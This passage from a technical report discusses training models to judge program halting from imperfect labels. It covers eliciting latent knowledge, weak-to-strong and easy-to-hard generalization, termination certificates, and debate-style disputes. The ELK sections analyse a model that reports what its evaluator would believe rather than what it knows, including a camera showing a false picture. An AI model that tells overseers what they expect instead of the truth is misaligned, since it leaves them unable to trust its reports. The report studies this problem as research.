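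The argument assumes that the labeler is a fixed program and never makes mistakes. A labeler that marks timeouts "does not halt" may well label q, but the label will be false. A group of mathematicians who keep inventing new methods may not correspond to any fixed program, so q may have no program to copy.

The argument also does not show how common the unlabeled programs are. The program q is longer than the labeler it contains, so a trainer who works with short programs may never encounter one like it. For example, mathematicians have correct labels for all five-state machines, and nobody has shown that the unsettled six-state machines cannot be decided in the usual theories.

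### Eliciting latent knowledge

A trainer might hope to avoid these limits with a model that understands programs better than the labeler does. If the model has worked out that a slow program halts, the trainer needs only an honest report from it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of training a model to give such reports and illustrated it with a story about a vault.

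In the story, an AI system protects a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. The predictor must represent this tampering somehow, because it forecasts the false picture correctly. The trainers add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter only on situations simple enough for people to judge with confidence.

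Two kinds of reporter fit this training data perfectly. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video. They give the same answers in simple situations but different ones when the camera shows a false picture. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one ordinary training would produce. But if the human labels contain any mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it copies them.

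When asked whether a program halts, the direct translator reports what the model's reasoning implies. The simulator predicts what the labeler would write, which might be "does not halt" for the loop that counts to 10^100.

#### The theorem of Friedl and colleagues

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. Some variables are *latent*, which means the evaluator can't observe them directly. The AI system, or agent, answers questions about the variables, and the evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in all of them. Friedl and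 colleagues call an agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess the *evaluation simulator*.

They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.

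Labeling programs that time out as "does not halt" resembles the case with predictable mistakes, because the model can often tell from a program's text that it will run for a long time. Dropping those programs from the training data resembles the case with perfect feedback. Friedl and colleagues give a similar example, in which an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which will be wrong when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

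Even with perfect feedback, the honest agent and the evaluation simulator both earn the highest reward throughout training, so a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training isn't indifferent, because it starts from particular weights and reaches some solutions more easily than others. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behavior alone, but it gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong and doesn't cover methods that also use the model's activations.

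#### Why halting falls partly outside the theorem

Friedl and colleagues mention in a footnote that an AI system might know more than people because it has more computation, but set this possibility aside. They assume that every agent makes the best possible use of what it knows. This excludes the case that matters most for halting, where the labeler and the model can both read the whole program. The program's text determines whether it halts, so a labeler who made perfect use of the text would never be wrong, and the theorem applies only if the labeler is wrong somewhere.

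The theorem fits if we treat the labeler as someone who sees only the first million steps of a run and never the program's text, so that anything after those steps is latent. In the invented example of 1,000 programs, 370 of the 400 timeouts never halt, so this labeler's best guess for any timeout is "never halts", which is wrong for 30 programs. If the model can predict these mistakes from the text, the result about predictable mistakes applies.

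Assuming perfect reasoning treats a lack of computation as a lack of information. This assumption gives the right answer about which rule fits the labels, but it ignores that the model's computation is limited too. An honest model that hasn't finished its computation could still be wrong about a program that halts slowly.

#### Could training prefer the honest answer?

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, a trainer can try to add a preference for the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* summarize 197 proposals from a contest the center held after Christiano and colleagues' report, and give objections to the main types. Several objections assume that the human simulator is simpler and faster than the direct translator, so training would tend to find some version of it. For halting, that assumption probably holds for some programs but not others,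 since ignoring a loop's bound can be easier than estimating its running time.

One proposal is to penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. For example, in a series of imagined robberies, a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames, and nobody watching can notice. The direct translator's answers hardly change at that point, but the human simulator suddenly switches to "the diamond is safe". In a close parallel, a model that has learned a time limit for programs switches its answer when a loop's bound crosses the limit.

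The center objects that a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world, as when someone inserts "not" into a sentence. Likewise, changing one digit of a loop's target can turn a halting program into one that runs forever. A penalty on sudden changes would therefore also penalize a model that has learned the intended concept. It would help only where the trainer already knows that an edit leaves the answer unchanged.

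### Strong models trained on weak labels

These arguments show what training could produce, and experiments can show what it tends to produce. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran an influential early set at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a larger model on those labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

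(accuracy after weak labels − accuracy of the small model) / (accuracy after correct labels − accuracy of the small model)

If the small model scores 60 per cent, the larger model scores 70 per cent after training on the small model's labels, and a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels scores 80 per cent, then the larger model has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Training that also rewarded GPT-4 for agreeing with its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the weakest labelers to more than 40 per cent with labelers closer in size to the larger model. For predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the share was usually about 10 per cent.

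The larger model can do better than its labels because it already has some grasp of the task from its earlier training, and the small model's mistakes are hard to predict. Mistakes from a time limit may be much easier to predict. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters:

- When they flipped correct labels at random, the trained model became much more accurate than its labels.
- When the model could reproduce the labeler's mistakes exactly from the features it saw, it hardly improved on the labeler.
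- When they put all the mistakes on the longest prompts, the model learned the mistakes much faster than it learned a small model's mistakes.
- When they wrote the labeler's verdict into every prompt, the average share of the gap recovered fell to 0.2 per cent, or 4.6 per cent with the added incentive.

Labeling timeouts "does not halt" mislabels programs that would halt after the time limit. These errors are more like the mistakes on long prompts than like random ones, so the good average results on language tasks are a poor guide to what a model would learn from such labels.

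Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, studied systematic mistakes in a simple mathematical model. If the weak labels are off by a consistent bias b, the trained model's expected squared error is at least

b² / (1 + η)²,

where η measures how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With η = 0, the model inherits the whole bias, however many labels it sees. A larger η reduces this part of the error but adds more of the starting model's own error.

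They propose instead to show the strong model some weak labels as examples, have it relabel the rest, and train on the new labels. In one test, the weak model answered in the voice of a pirate and named the wrong actor in a film. After seeing such examples, GPT-3.5 kept the voice and named the right actor. For halting, one might hope that a model shown labels with a few mistakes would recognize that the labels are about halting and correct the mistakes.

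According to Somerstep and colleagues' theory, the method works if the strong model already has the target concept and the weak labels don't resemble any of the model's other concepts. A model that has the concept of halting may also have the concept of halting within a million steps. If the labels come from running each program for at most a million steps, the second concept fits them perfectly, and the model would be right to infer it.

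More recent methods use no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model search for labels that are logically consistent and that it can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On a set of school mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. But labels for "halts within a million steps" are just as consistent as labels for "halts", so consistency alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

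*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods in less favorable conditions, along with methods that learn from easy labeled examples. In one test, each mathematics problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Performance fell most when the added feature was very noticeable. Combining the two kinds of method helped only partly, and no method was reliable across the tests.

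### From short problems to longer ones

If the trainer drops the timeouts and adds proofs of non-halting, the labels are correct, but none of them are for programs that halt slowly. The experiments closest to this case train a model on easy problems with correct labels and test it on harder ones, which researchers call *easy-to-hard generalization*. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles rated by how hard people find them. Models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as without the training, or slightly worse.

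Some newer experiments measure the length of a solution, which human ratings don't. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic word problems in which each step of reasoning depends on the one before. They rewarded correct final answers on problems with one to five steps, then tested the models on problems with up to 18. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

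| Model | 5 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 39% → 90% | 16% → 87% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 75% → 98% | 70% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 66% → 80% | 59% → 81% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 98% → 98% | 94% → 95% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

Every model's accuracy declines gradually as problems get longer. If a model had learned a rule that applied only up to five steps, its accuracy would drop suddenly at six. If every step carried the same risk of a mistake, accuracy at ten steps would be the square of accuracy at five. That would be 96 per cent for the larger Llama model, which scored 94, and 81 per cent for the smaller one, which scored only 60. The smaller model therefore makes more mistakes per step on longer problems.

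The type of training also matters. On two other kinds of problem, Mordig and colleagues found that training models to imitate worked solutions could make them worse at long problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on graph problems. After training on small graphs, every method except plain imitation improved results on larger ones. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, results barely improved or got worse. So a model that learns about halting from Python programs may not apply what it learned to Turing machines.

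Whether training succeeds can depend on the mix of problem lengths. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) found that models trained by reward on a mixture of simple and moderately complex problems succeeded on more complex ones they had never seen. Training on only the most complex problems failed, and so did training on only very simple ones. For halting, this suggests including programs with a wide range of running times up to the limit, not mostly programs that stop after a few steps.

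Other results are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the problems in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them. They found that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared models each trained on one of five difficulty levels, and those trained on the easier levels failed to generalize to harder ones. Both papers measure difficulty by how models perform or use mixed problem sets, so their harder problems may need new ideas as well as more steps.

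More computation doesn't always help on longer problems either. *DART* (2026) counts a maze or puzzle as harder if its shortest solution is longer. It builds on earlier networks that repeat the same internal step and can repeat it more times on a larger problem. The original versions often got worse with more repetitions, a failure known as "overthinking".

### How far this carries over to slow halters

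These experiments give some reason to hope that a language model trained on correct labels for fast programs will also correctly judge many programs that take a long time to halt. In Mordig and colleagues' study, the models didn't treat the longest problem in training as a boundary. But the inference is weak, because none of these experiments trained a model on halting labels from limited runs, and halting differs from their tasks in several ways.

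Showing that a long-running program halts doesn't necessarily take long reasoning. *OMEGA* (2025) trains on simple mathematics problems and tests on harder ones of the same type, with problems chosen so that higher complexity demands more sophisticated reasoning. But the same argument shows that the loops to 100 and to 10^100 halt, so generalizing from one to the other could be easier than any generalization tested in these studies. The five-state machine that halts only after 47 million steps has no such short argument, so the results on difficult problems are more relevant to machines like it.

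Word problems also have no simple rule that gives correct answers for problems of up to five steps and a definite wrong answer for longer ones. For halting, there is such a rule, which is to answer "never halts" whenever the run looks too long. It fits all the correct labels, and a model can apply it without solving anything. So a gradual decline in accuracy as arithmetic problems get longer doesn't rule out a sharp change in the model's verdicts as programs run longer.

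The distances differ too. Eighteen steps is less than four times five, while a slow halter can exceed the time limit by any factor.

The outcome may also depend heavily on what a model knew before this training. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic because the models had probably seen similar tasks in earlier training. A language model has likewise read definitions of halting and many explanations of why particular loops end, and the labels may only need to bring this knowledge out. *CWM* notes that the finite execution records used to train its model can't show that a program runs forever, yet the model judged termination well when it reasoned at length. A classifier trained from scratch, like Alon and David's, has no such knowledge, so success with language models is weak evidence of how it would classify a program that halts slowly.

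## Training signals from certificates, longer runs and consistency rules

If none of the labeled programs halts slowly, "halts" and "halts quickly" fit the labels equally well. The most direct remedy is therefore feedback about programs that do halt slowly. A trainer can get some from certificates, longer runs, stronger theories, and rules that require a model's verdicts to be consistent with each other.

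### Certificates that a program halts

The loop to 10^100 has three lines:

```
i = 0
while i < 10^100:
    i = i + 1
```

Its ranking function, 10^100 − i, lets the labeler correctly write "halts" without running the loop. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (Ben-Amram, Genaim and Ouaknine, 2025) traces the method back to Turing in 1948. In general, a ranking function gives a value to each *state* of a running program (the values of its variables and its place in the code), and this value must fall at every step. The values can be whole numbers from 0 up, or come from any other order in which they cannot keep falling forever.

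Every program that halts has a ranking function, because the number of steps left is itself a ranking function. Searching through all ranking functions would therefore be as hard as the halting problem, so practical tools search a limited class. A common choice is a *linear* ranking function, which is a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. It must be at least 0 when a pass through the loop begins and fall by at least 1 during the pass.

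Ben-Amram and colleagues describe how hard this search is for programs whose steps consist of linear equations and inequalities. If the variables can take fractional values, a tool can decide in polynomial time whether a linear ranking function exists. For whole numbers the problem is coNP-complete, and every known method needs exponential time in the worst case. The problem gets much harder if the function only has to work from certain starting values, and for whole numbers the time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

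Limiting the class also creates a new surrogate, "has a certificate the tool can find", which can be wrong about a program that halts almost at once. Ben-Amram and colleagues give the example of a loop that doubles x and triples y as long as both are at least 1 and x is at least y. The loop always ends because y catches up with x. From x = 1,000 and y = 1, it takes only 18 passes. But no linear ranking function works for all starting values, so a labeler who used only linear ranking functions would leave the program unlabeled. Running every program first and using the tool only on those that time out avoids this particular mistake.

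### Certificates that a program never halts

The earlier loop that adds 2 and never meets its odd target also has three lines:

```
i = 0
while i != 10^100 + 1:
    i = i + 2
```

A *recurrent set* is a non-empty set of states in which every state has a next state that is also in the set. A program that takes no inputs can never leave such a set once it enters. If a program takes inputs, the definition only requires that some choice of inputs keeps it inside. For this loop, the states with an even i form a recurrent set. The run starts in the set at 0, adding 2 keeps i even, and the target lies outside the set.

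Recurrent sets can in principle certify every program that never halts, since the states of an endless run form one. *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* (2021) bases its certificates on this equivalence. But tools again have to limit the search, often to sets described by linear inequalities. For the loop above, such a set is a range of values of i. Any range that contains 0 and every value the run reaches also contains 10^100 + 1, where the loop would stop. The values above 10^100 + 1 do form a recurrent set, but a tool must then show that the run gets there, which takes about 5 × 10^99 passes unless the tool deduces that i is always even. *DynamiTe* (2020), a tool that derives candidate sets from recorded runs, checks that the run reaches the set and returns "unknown" if it finds no valid set.

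Some certificates reintroduce a time limit. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detects Turing machines that return to an earlier configuration, meaning the same state, head position and tape. The developers ran it on five-state machines with a limit of 1,000 steps. A model trained only on its "never halts" verdicts could learn "repeats a configuration within 1,000 steps" instead of "never halts".

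Other methods work regardless of how soon a pattern appears. For one machine whose first 10,000 steps look extremely complex, Blanchard and colleagues work backwards from the configuration in which it would halt. They reach a contradiction after three steps back, so no run longer than three steps can end there. Since the machine was still running after 10,000 steps, it never halts.

A certificate can also produce a false label if it describes a slightly different program. Ben-Amram and colleagues discuss a loop that multiplies x by 3/2 as long as x is at least 2. If x can be a fraction, the loop never ends, and "x is at least 2" is a recurrent set. But if x must stay a whole number, the loop stops when the next value would be a fraction. Starting from 8, x reaches 12, 18 and 27, and then the loop stops. A tool that treats whole numbers as fractions would certify that this loop runs forever.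 Machine integers need the same care because they wrap around when they get too large.

### What a model can still learn from certificates

In the invented example of 1,000 programs, 600 halt within the time limit, 30 halt later and 370 never halt. Suppose tools find ranking functions for 20 of the 30 that halt later and recurrent sets for 200 of the 370 that never halt. That leaves 180 programs without a label, of which 10 halt and 170 don't.

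| What the model learns | Correct on the 820 labeled programs | Correct on the 180 unlabeled programs |
|---|---|---|
| "Halts within t steps" | 800 | 170 |
| "Has a halting certificate the tools can find" | 820 | 170 |
| "Has no non-halting certificate the tools can find" | 820 | 10 |
| "Halts" | 820 | 180 |

A finished run counts as a halting certificate here. The 20 slow programs certified to halt are now evidence against the surrogate "halts within the time limit", but two surrogates about the tools still fit every label. Better tools shrink the unlabeled group but don't eliminate it.

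A trainer can test for these surrogates by leaving one tool out of training. For example, the training labels could come from linear ranking functions, and the test could use loops that need a pair of quantities, like the earlier loop that subtracts y from x and adds 1 to y. A model that has learned only which loops the training tool can prove halt should answer "never halts" on those loops. The test also needs closely similar loops that never halt, since a model that answers "halts" for every unfamiliar loop would otherwise pass. If the model gets both groups right, it has learned more than what the training tool can prove, though perhaps not more than what the trainer's other tools can.

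### Longer runs and answers that settle

Running the timed-out programs for longer needs no new method, and those that halt in the extra time are slow halters that the old limit missed. Suppose, as in the earlier extrapolation, that a tenfold increase in the limit catches 15 of the 30 slow halters and the next catches about 7.5. Each new label then takes up to 240 million steps for the first increase and about 4.6 billion for the second. After each increase, the surrogate is still "halts within t steps", with a larger t.

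Two papers in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied what happens if the process never stops. *Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) considers an algorithm that produces an endless series of guesses. It solves a problem *in the limit* if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) describes a machine that may change its answer any finite number of times. Its last answer must be right, but nobody needs to be able to tell which answer is last.

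The earlier system that answers "never halts" until a program stops solves halting in this sense, with at most one change of answer. Putnam also asked when a fixed number of changes is enough. Two changes are enough for the question of whether exactly one of two programs halts, because the answer starts as "no", changes to "yes" if one program stops, and changes back to "no" if the other stops too.

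A halting label in a training set can change only from wrong to right as the program runs longer, so more running time never makes the labels worse. In any finite collection, all the labels are correct after some finite time. But no algorithm can compute that time from the programs, and we know it for five-state Turing machines only because mathematicians determined whether each one halts.

Putnam proved that a machine can settle membership in a set by trial and error exactly when the set could be decided with access to correct answers about halting. Whether a program halts on *every* input can't be settled this way, but it can be handled with two nested limits. The inner limit settles, for each n, whether the program halts on inputs 1 to n, and the outer limit lets n grow. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) shows that repeating the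 limit operation a finite number of times reaches every function definable in arithmetic. With two limits, though, an answer can stay wrong for as long as anyone watches, either because the run is too short or because the decisive input hasn't come up.

A trainer may get more from longer runs by using them as a test. The trainer can take a model trained with a limit of one million steps and ask it about programs that halt after one million to ten million steps. If the model answers "never halts" for most of them, it has probably learned the limit or can't reason about these programs, and the crossed design described earlier can distinguish these explanations. If it answers correctly, it can handle runs up to ten times longer than the training limit, but that is little evidence that it can handle a loop to 10^100.

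### Stronger theories

A labeler who searches a theory T for proofs that programs never halt will get no answer about the program that looks for a contradiction in T. A labeler who trusts T can naturally add the axiom "T is consistent". The new theory, T₁, immediately proves that this program never halts. T₁ can't prove its own consistency either, so the labeler can add "T₁ is consistent" to get T₂. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that each theory in this sequence is strictly stronger than the last, provided that T proves no false statement that a program halts.

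*Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (Turing, 1939) continues the sequence past the finite stages. Stage ω, the first infinite stage, combines everything provable in T, T₁, T₂ and so on. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that stage ω is consistent, and the sequence can go on from there. Adding an axiom requires trusting that it is true, because a false axiom can certify false labels. It takes no computation, though finding proofs still does.

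#### Turing's theorem and its catch

Turing proved something that looks too good to be true. For any program M that never halts, some version of stage ω + 1 proves that M never halts. There are different versions because stage ω has infinitely many axioms, and someone has to supply a program that lists them. The construction, which Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, discusses in terms of halting, uses a list L made specially for M:

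1. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, L runs M for n steps.
2. If M hasn't halted, L lists the axioms of Tₙ.
3. If M has halted, L lists the axiom "the theory that L lists is consistent".

If M halted, the theory would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would then be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, M never halts. Stage ω + 1 adds exactly the axiom that the theory is consistent, so it proves that M never halts.

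When M never halts, L lists the same axioms as an ordinary list of stage ω would, but a labeler can't know this without already knowing that M never halts. If the labeler builds L for a machine that halts after a trillion steps, the result is an inconsistent theory that "proves" that the machine runs forever. The labeler therefore learns nothing about M beyond what they already needed to know to choose L.

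#### A Goodstein program

Consistency axioms also can't certify every program that halts on all inputs. One example is a program that receives a whole number, generates the Goodstein sequence from it and stops at 0. This program has a ranking function, but the values are not ordinary whole numbers. The rank is the current term written in the current base, with the base replaced by w, which stands for something larger than any whole number.

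| Base | Term | Written in that base | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | w^w |
| 3 | 26 | 2 × 3^2 + 2 × 3 + 2 | 2w^2 + 2w + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2 × 4^2 + 2 × 4 + 1 | 2w^2 + 2w + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 × 5^2 + 2 × 5 | 2w^2 + 2w |
| 6 | 83 | 2 × 6^2 + 6 + 5 | 2w^2 + w + 5 |

The terms grow, but the rank falls at each step because changing the base leaves it unchanged and subtracting 1 lowers it. Ranks of this kind cannot fall forever, so the sequence reaches 0. Each starting number only requires the argument for exponents stacked to some fixed height, and Peano arithmetic can justify it for any one height but not for all heights at once.

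Adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to Peano arithmetic isn't enough to prove that the Goodstein program halts on every input. The axiom is equivalent to the claim that a certain program q never halts. Suppose there were such a proof. Then Peano arithmetic alone could prove that a combined program, which runs the Goodstein program and q side by side and stops when either stops, halts on every input. Since q never stops, the combined program takes at least as long as the Goodstein program. But the Goodstein program eventually takes longer than any program that Peano arithmetic can prove halts on every input, so no such proof exists. The same argument covers any number of true axioms of the form "this program never halts".

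A stronger kind of axiom, *uniform reflection*, does help. Uniform reflection for T assumes that, for every arithmetical property A and every number n, if T proves that n has A, then n has A. Peano arithmetic can prove that, for every n, it has a proof that the Goodstein program halts on n. With one use of uniform reflection for Peano arithmetic, we can then prove that the program halts on every n.

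#### Which path to follow

Turing conjectured that repeating a related principle would lead to every truth of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) reports that Solomon Feferman refuted this conjecture in 1962 but proved the corresponding result for uniform reflection. Every true arithmetical statement has a proof at some stage, if the axioms are listed suitably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* describes this result as much stronger than Turing's theorem. Pakhomov and colleagues also work out how many stages are necessary. ω + 1 stages of uniform reflection are enough to prove any true statement that a particular program halts on every input.

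As with Turing's theorem, the right list depends on the statement to be proved. Pakhomov and colleagues explain why no single computable choice works for every statement. Such a choice would give a consistent theory, with axioms a program can list, that proves every true statement of the form "p never halts", and this would make halting decidable. *Progressions of theories*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, emphasizes that the completeness results depend essentially on contrived definitions of the axioms.

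Feferman also showed that some paths through the infinite stages lead to every arithmetical truth. But such a path is harder to define than arithmetical truth itself. A formula of the form "there is a set of whole numbers such that ...", followed by a statement of arithmetic about the set, can define arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no formula of this form can define such a path.

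Going a few natural steps beyond Peano arithmetic is still worthwhile for a trainer. The stronger theories certify some additional programs, and by Gödel's speed-up theorem they can shorten some proofs enough to fit the proof budget. The training target is still a surrogate, "has a certificate in the theories the labeler accepts".

### Verdicts that must agree along a run

A different kind of signal needs no label for the program at all. If a program is running, then it halts from its current state exactly when it halts from the next one. A trainer can therefore impose two rules on a model that judges states:

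1. A state that has not halted gets the same verdict as its successor.
2. A halted state gets the verdict "halts".

Together, the two rules require the verdict "halts" for every state from which the program halts. The proof, which is this report's own and not cited from the literature, is by induction on the number of steps left. A state with no steps left has halted, so rule 2 gives it "halts". Now suppose every state with n steps left gets "halts". A state with n + 1 steps left has a successor with n steps left, so by rule 1 it gets "halts" too.

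No time limit can satisfy both rules if some program halts only after that limit. Under "halts within a million steps", a state with 1,000,001 steps left is labeled "never halts" while its successor is labeled "halts", which breaks rule 1. Checking rule 1 can therefore expose the conflict for any such limit, even if nobody knows what the limit is.

The rules don't determine which verdict to give a run that never ends. All its states must get the same verdict, but it can be either "halts" or "never halts", so a model that always answers "halts" follows both rules. Removing discounting from the reward for halting leaves the same choice open.

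#### Where the surrogate can hide

The induction requires rule 1 to hold at every state, but training can check only some states. On a run of a billion steps, a model that has learned "halts within a million steps" instead of "halts" breaks the rule at only one step. A check of one random step has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the violation.

A model that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts can make the break almost invisible. If its probability of "halts" rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a million steps, each step changes it by a millionth, and the squared differences add up to only a millionth. Penalizing absolute differences is better, because they add up to at least 1 however the model spreads the change. But this is still a very weak signal when averaged over a billion steps.

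For some programs, a trainer can quickly find two neighboring states where the model's verdicts differ. The loop to 10^100 can start at any value of i, so the trainer can ask about a start at 0 and a start three below the target. If the model answers "never halts" to the first and "halts" to the second, the trainer asks about the value halfway between and keeps halving the interval. About 333 questions are enough. The trainer must be able to write down a state from the middle of the run without running the program. For a more complicated program, this requires an acceleration, a proved shortcut of the kind researchers use for six-state Turing machines.

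When neighboring states get different verdicts, it is safer to treat the later state's verdict as the target and adjust the earlier one, so that the answer passes backwards from the halted state. If training instead makes both verdicts "never halts", the disagreement only moves one step closer to the end of the run.

#### Adding a reason to answer "never halts"

The intended concept applies "halts" only where the two rules force it, so it applies "halts" less than any other concept that follows them. That suggests a small penalty for every answer of "halts". But the penalty can bring the time limit back. If breaking rule 1 once adds a penalty of 1 and each "halts" adds a millionth of that, then on a run of a billion steps, a model with a million-step limit avoids 999 in penalties for "halts" and incurs 1 for breaking the rule.

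Recurrent sets are a better addition. Each one certifies "never halts" for all the states in it, so a model that always answers "halts" now gets some labels wrong. The rules and these labels still allow the answer "halts" for any endless run without a certificate. By the argument about correct labelers, every labeler that is a fixed program leaves some such run uncertified.

#### The same rules for proofs

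A trainer can apply the same idea to provability by requiring the model to label every axiom of T "provable", along with any statement that follows by one of T's rules from statements it has labeled "provable". By induction on proof length, the model must then label every theorem "provable". These requirements rule out learning "has a short proof" instead, but a model can again satisfy them by calling every statement provable.

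One can add the requirement that a statement and its negation never both get "provable". If T is consistent, every statement that T refutes must then get "not provable", but a statement that T leaves open can still get either verdict. A set of verdicts meets all these requirements exactly when the statements marked "provable" are the theorems of a consistent theory that extends T. Provability in T qualifies. If T proves only truths, truth also qualifies, as does provability in any stronger theory that proves only truths. Provability in some false theories qualifies too, such as Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Consistency rules can therefore remove a proof budget from what a model learns, but they don't determine whether it learns "provable in T" or "true".

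The table assumes that the training set includes enough cases for each signal to matter, and that the consistency rules hold everywhere.

| Signal | Main cost | Surrogate it rules out | Surrogate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking functions and recurrent sets | A search for each program | "Halts within t steps" | "Has a certificate the tool can find" |
| Runs of T steps instead of t | Up to T steps for each timeout | "Halts within t steps" | "Halts within T steps" |
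| Consistency or reflection axioms | Trust in each new theory, and a proof search | "Has a certificate in the old theory" | "Has a certificate in the new theory" |
| Same verdict for a state and its successor, "halts" for halted states | Two verdicts for each step checked | Every time limit | "Always halts", or either verdict on any endless run |
| The same rules with recurrent sets | The checks and the search | "Always halts" | "Has no non-halting certificate the tool can find" |
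| Closure under proof rules, never both a statement and its negation | Several verdicts for each rule checked | "Has a short proof" | "Provable in some consistent extension of T" |

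## Training signals from disputes and from delayed payment

Certificates and longer runs require the labeler to do work on every program. A trainer can shift most of that work to the models by having two of them dispute whether a program halts and rewarding the winner. The trainer can also leave the question open and reward a prediction whenever a proof arrives, however late.

### A dispute about one program

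One player, the claimant, tries to show that a program halts by naming a number t and claiming that the program halts within t steps. The other player, the denier, disputes this. The judge runs the program for t steps, and the claimant wins if it has stopped. The denier wins if the program is still running or if the claimant named no number. The trainer labels the program "halts" or "does not halt" according to who won.

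In this simple form, the judge still has to do t steps of work. The judge does less work if the players first narrow the dispute to a single step. They agree on the program's state at step 0, because anyone can read it from the text. They disagree about the state at step t, where the claimant's version has halted and the denier's has not. In each round, both players write down the state halfway through the disputed stretch. If their states match, the dispute moves to the second half, and otherwise it moves to the first half.

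Suppose a program counts to 16, adding 1 at each step. The claimant falsely says it has halted by step 8 with the counter at 16, and the denier says the counter is at 8 at that step.

1. At step 4, the claimant says 8 and the denier says 4, so the dispute moves to steps 0 to 4.
2. At step 2, both say 2, so it moves to steps 2 to 4.
3. At step 3, both say 3, so only the step from 3 to 4 is left.

The judge adds 1 to 3 and gets 4. The claimant had said 8 and loses.

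For t = 10^12, the stretch shrinks as follows.

| Rounds played | Longest stretch still in dispute (steps) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 10 | 976,562,500 |
| 20 | 953,675 |
| 30 | 932 |
| 39 | 2 |
| 40 | 1 |

After 40 rounds, the judge carries out one step instead of a trillion. A player who always writes down the true state can't lose, because this player accepts only true states. The last state both players accept is therefore true, and the judge's step from there leads to the state the truthful player wrote down.

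The game assumes *commitment*, meaning players can't change a state after writing it down. Otherwise, the claimant in the example could withdraw the 8 at step 4 once the dispute reached it and say the mistake was in the second half.

Commitment is easy when states are small, but a program that runs for 10^12 steps may fill billions of memory cells. The players can then send a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the state, and at the end reveal only the cells that the last step uses. This works if nobody can find two different states with the same hash. Such pairs exist because there are more states than hashes, and a player with unlimited computation could find them, so unlimited players would have to send whole states.

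### Who wins, with and without limits on the players

If both players know everything about the program, the claimant wins exactly when it halts, because only then is there a correct t to name. A player who has learned "halts within a million steps" loses on programs that halt later, whether as claimant or denier.

No program can play this game well, because a program that did could decide whether any program halts. A claimant with unlimited time can run a program until it halts and then name the step, but if the program never halts, the claimant runs it forever without naming a step or giving up. The trainer therefore gets "does not halt" labels only if the claimant has a deadline. Those labels then mean "no halting time was found by the deadline", which is itself a surrogate for "does not halt".

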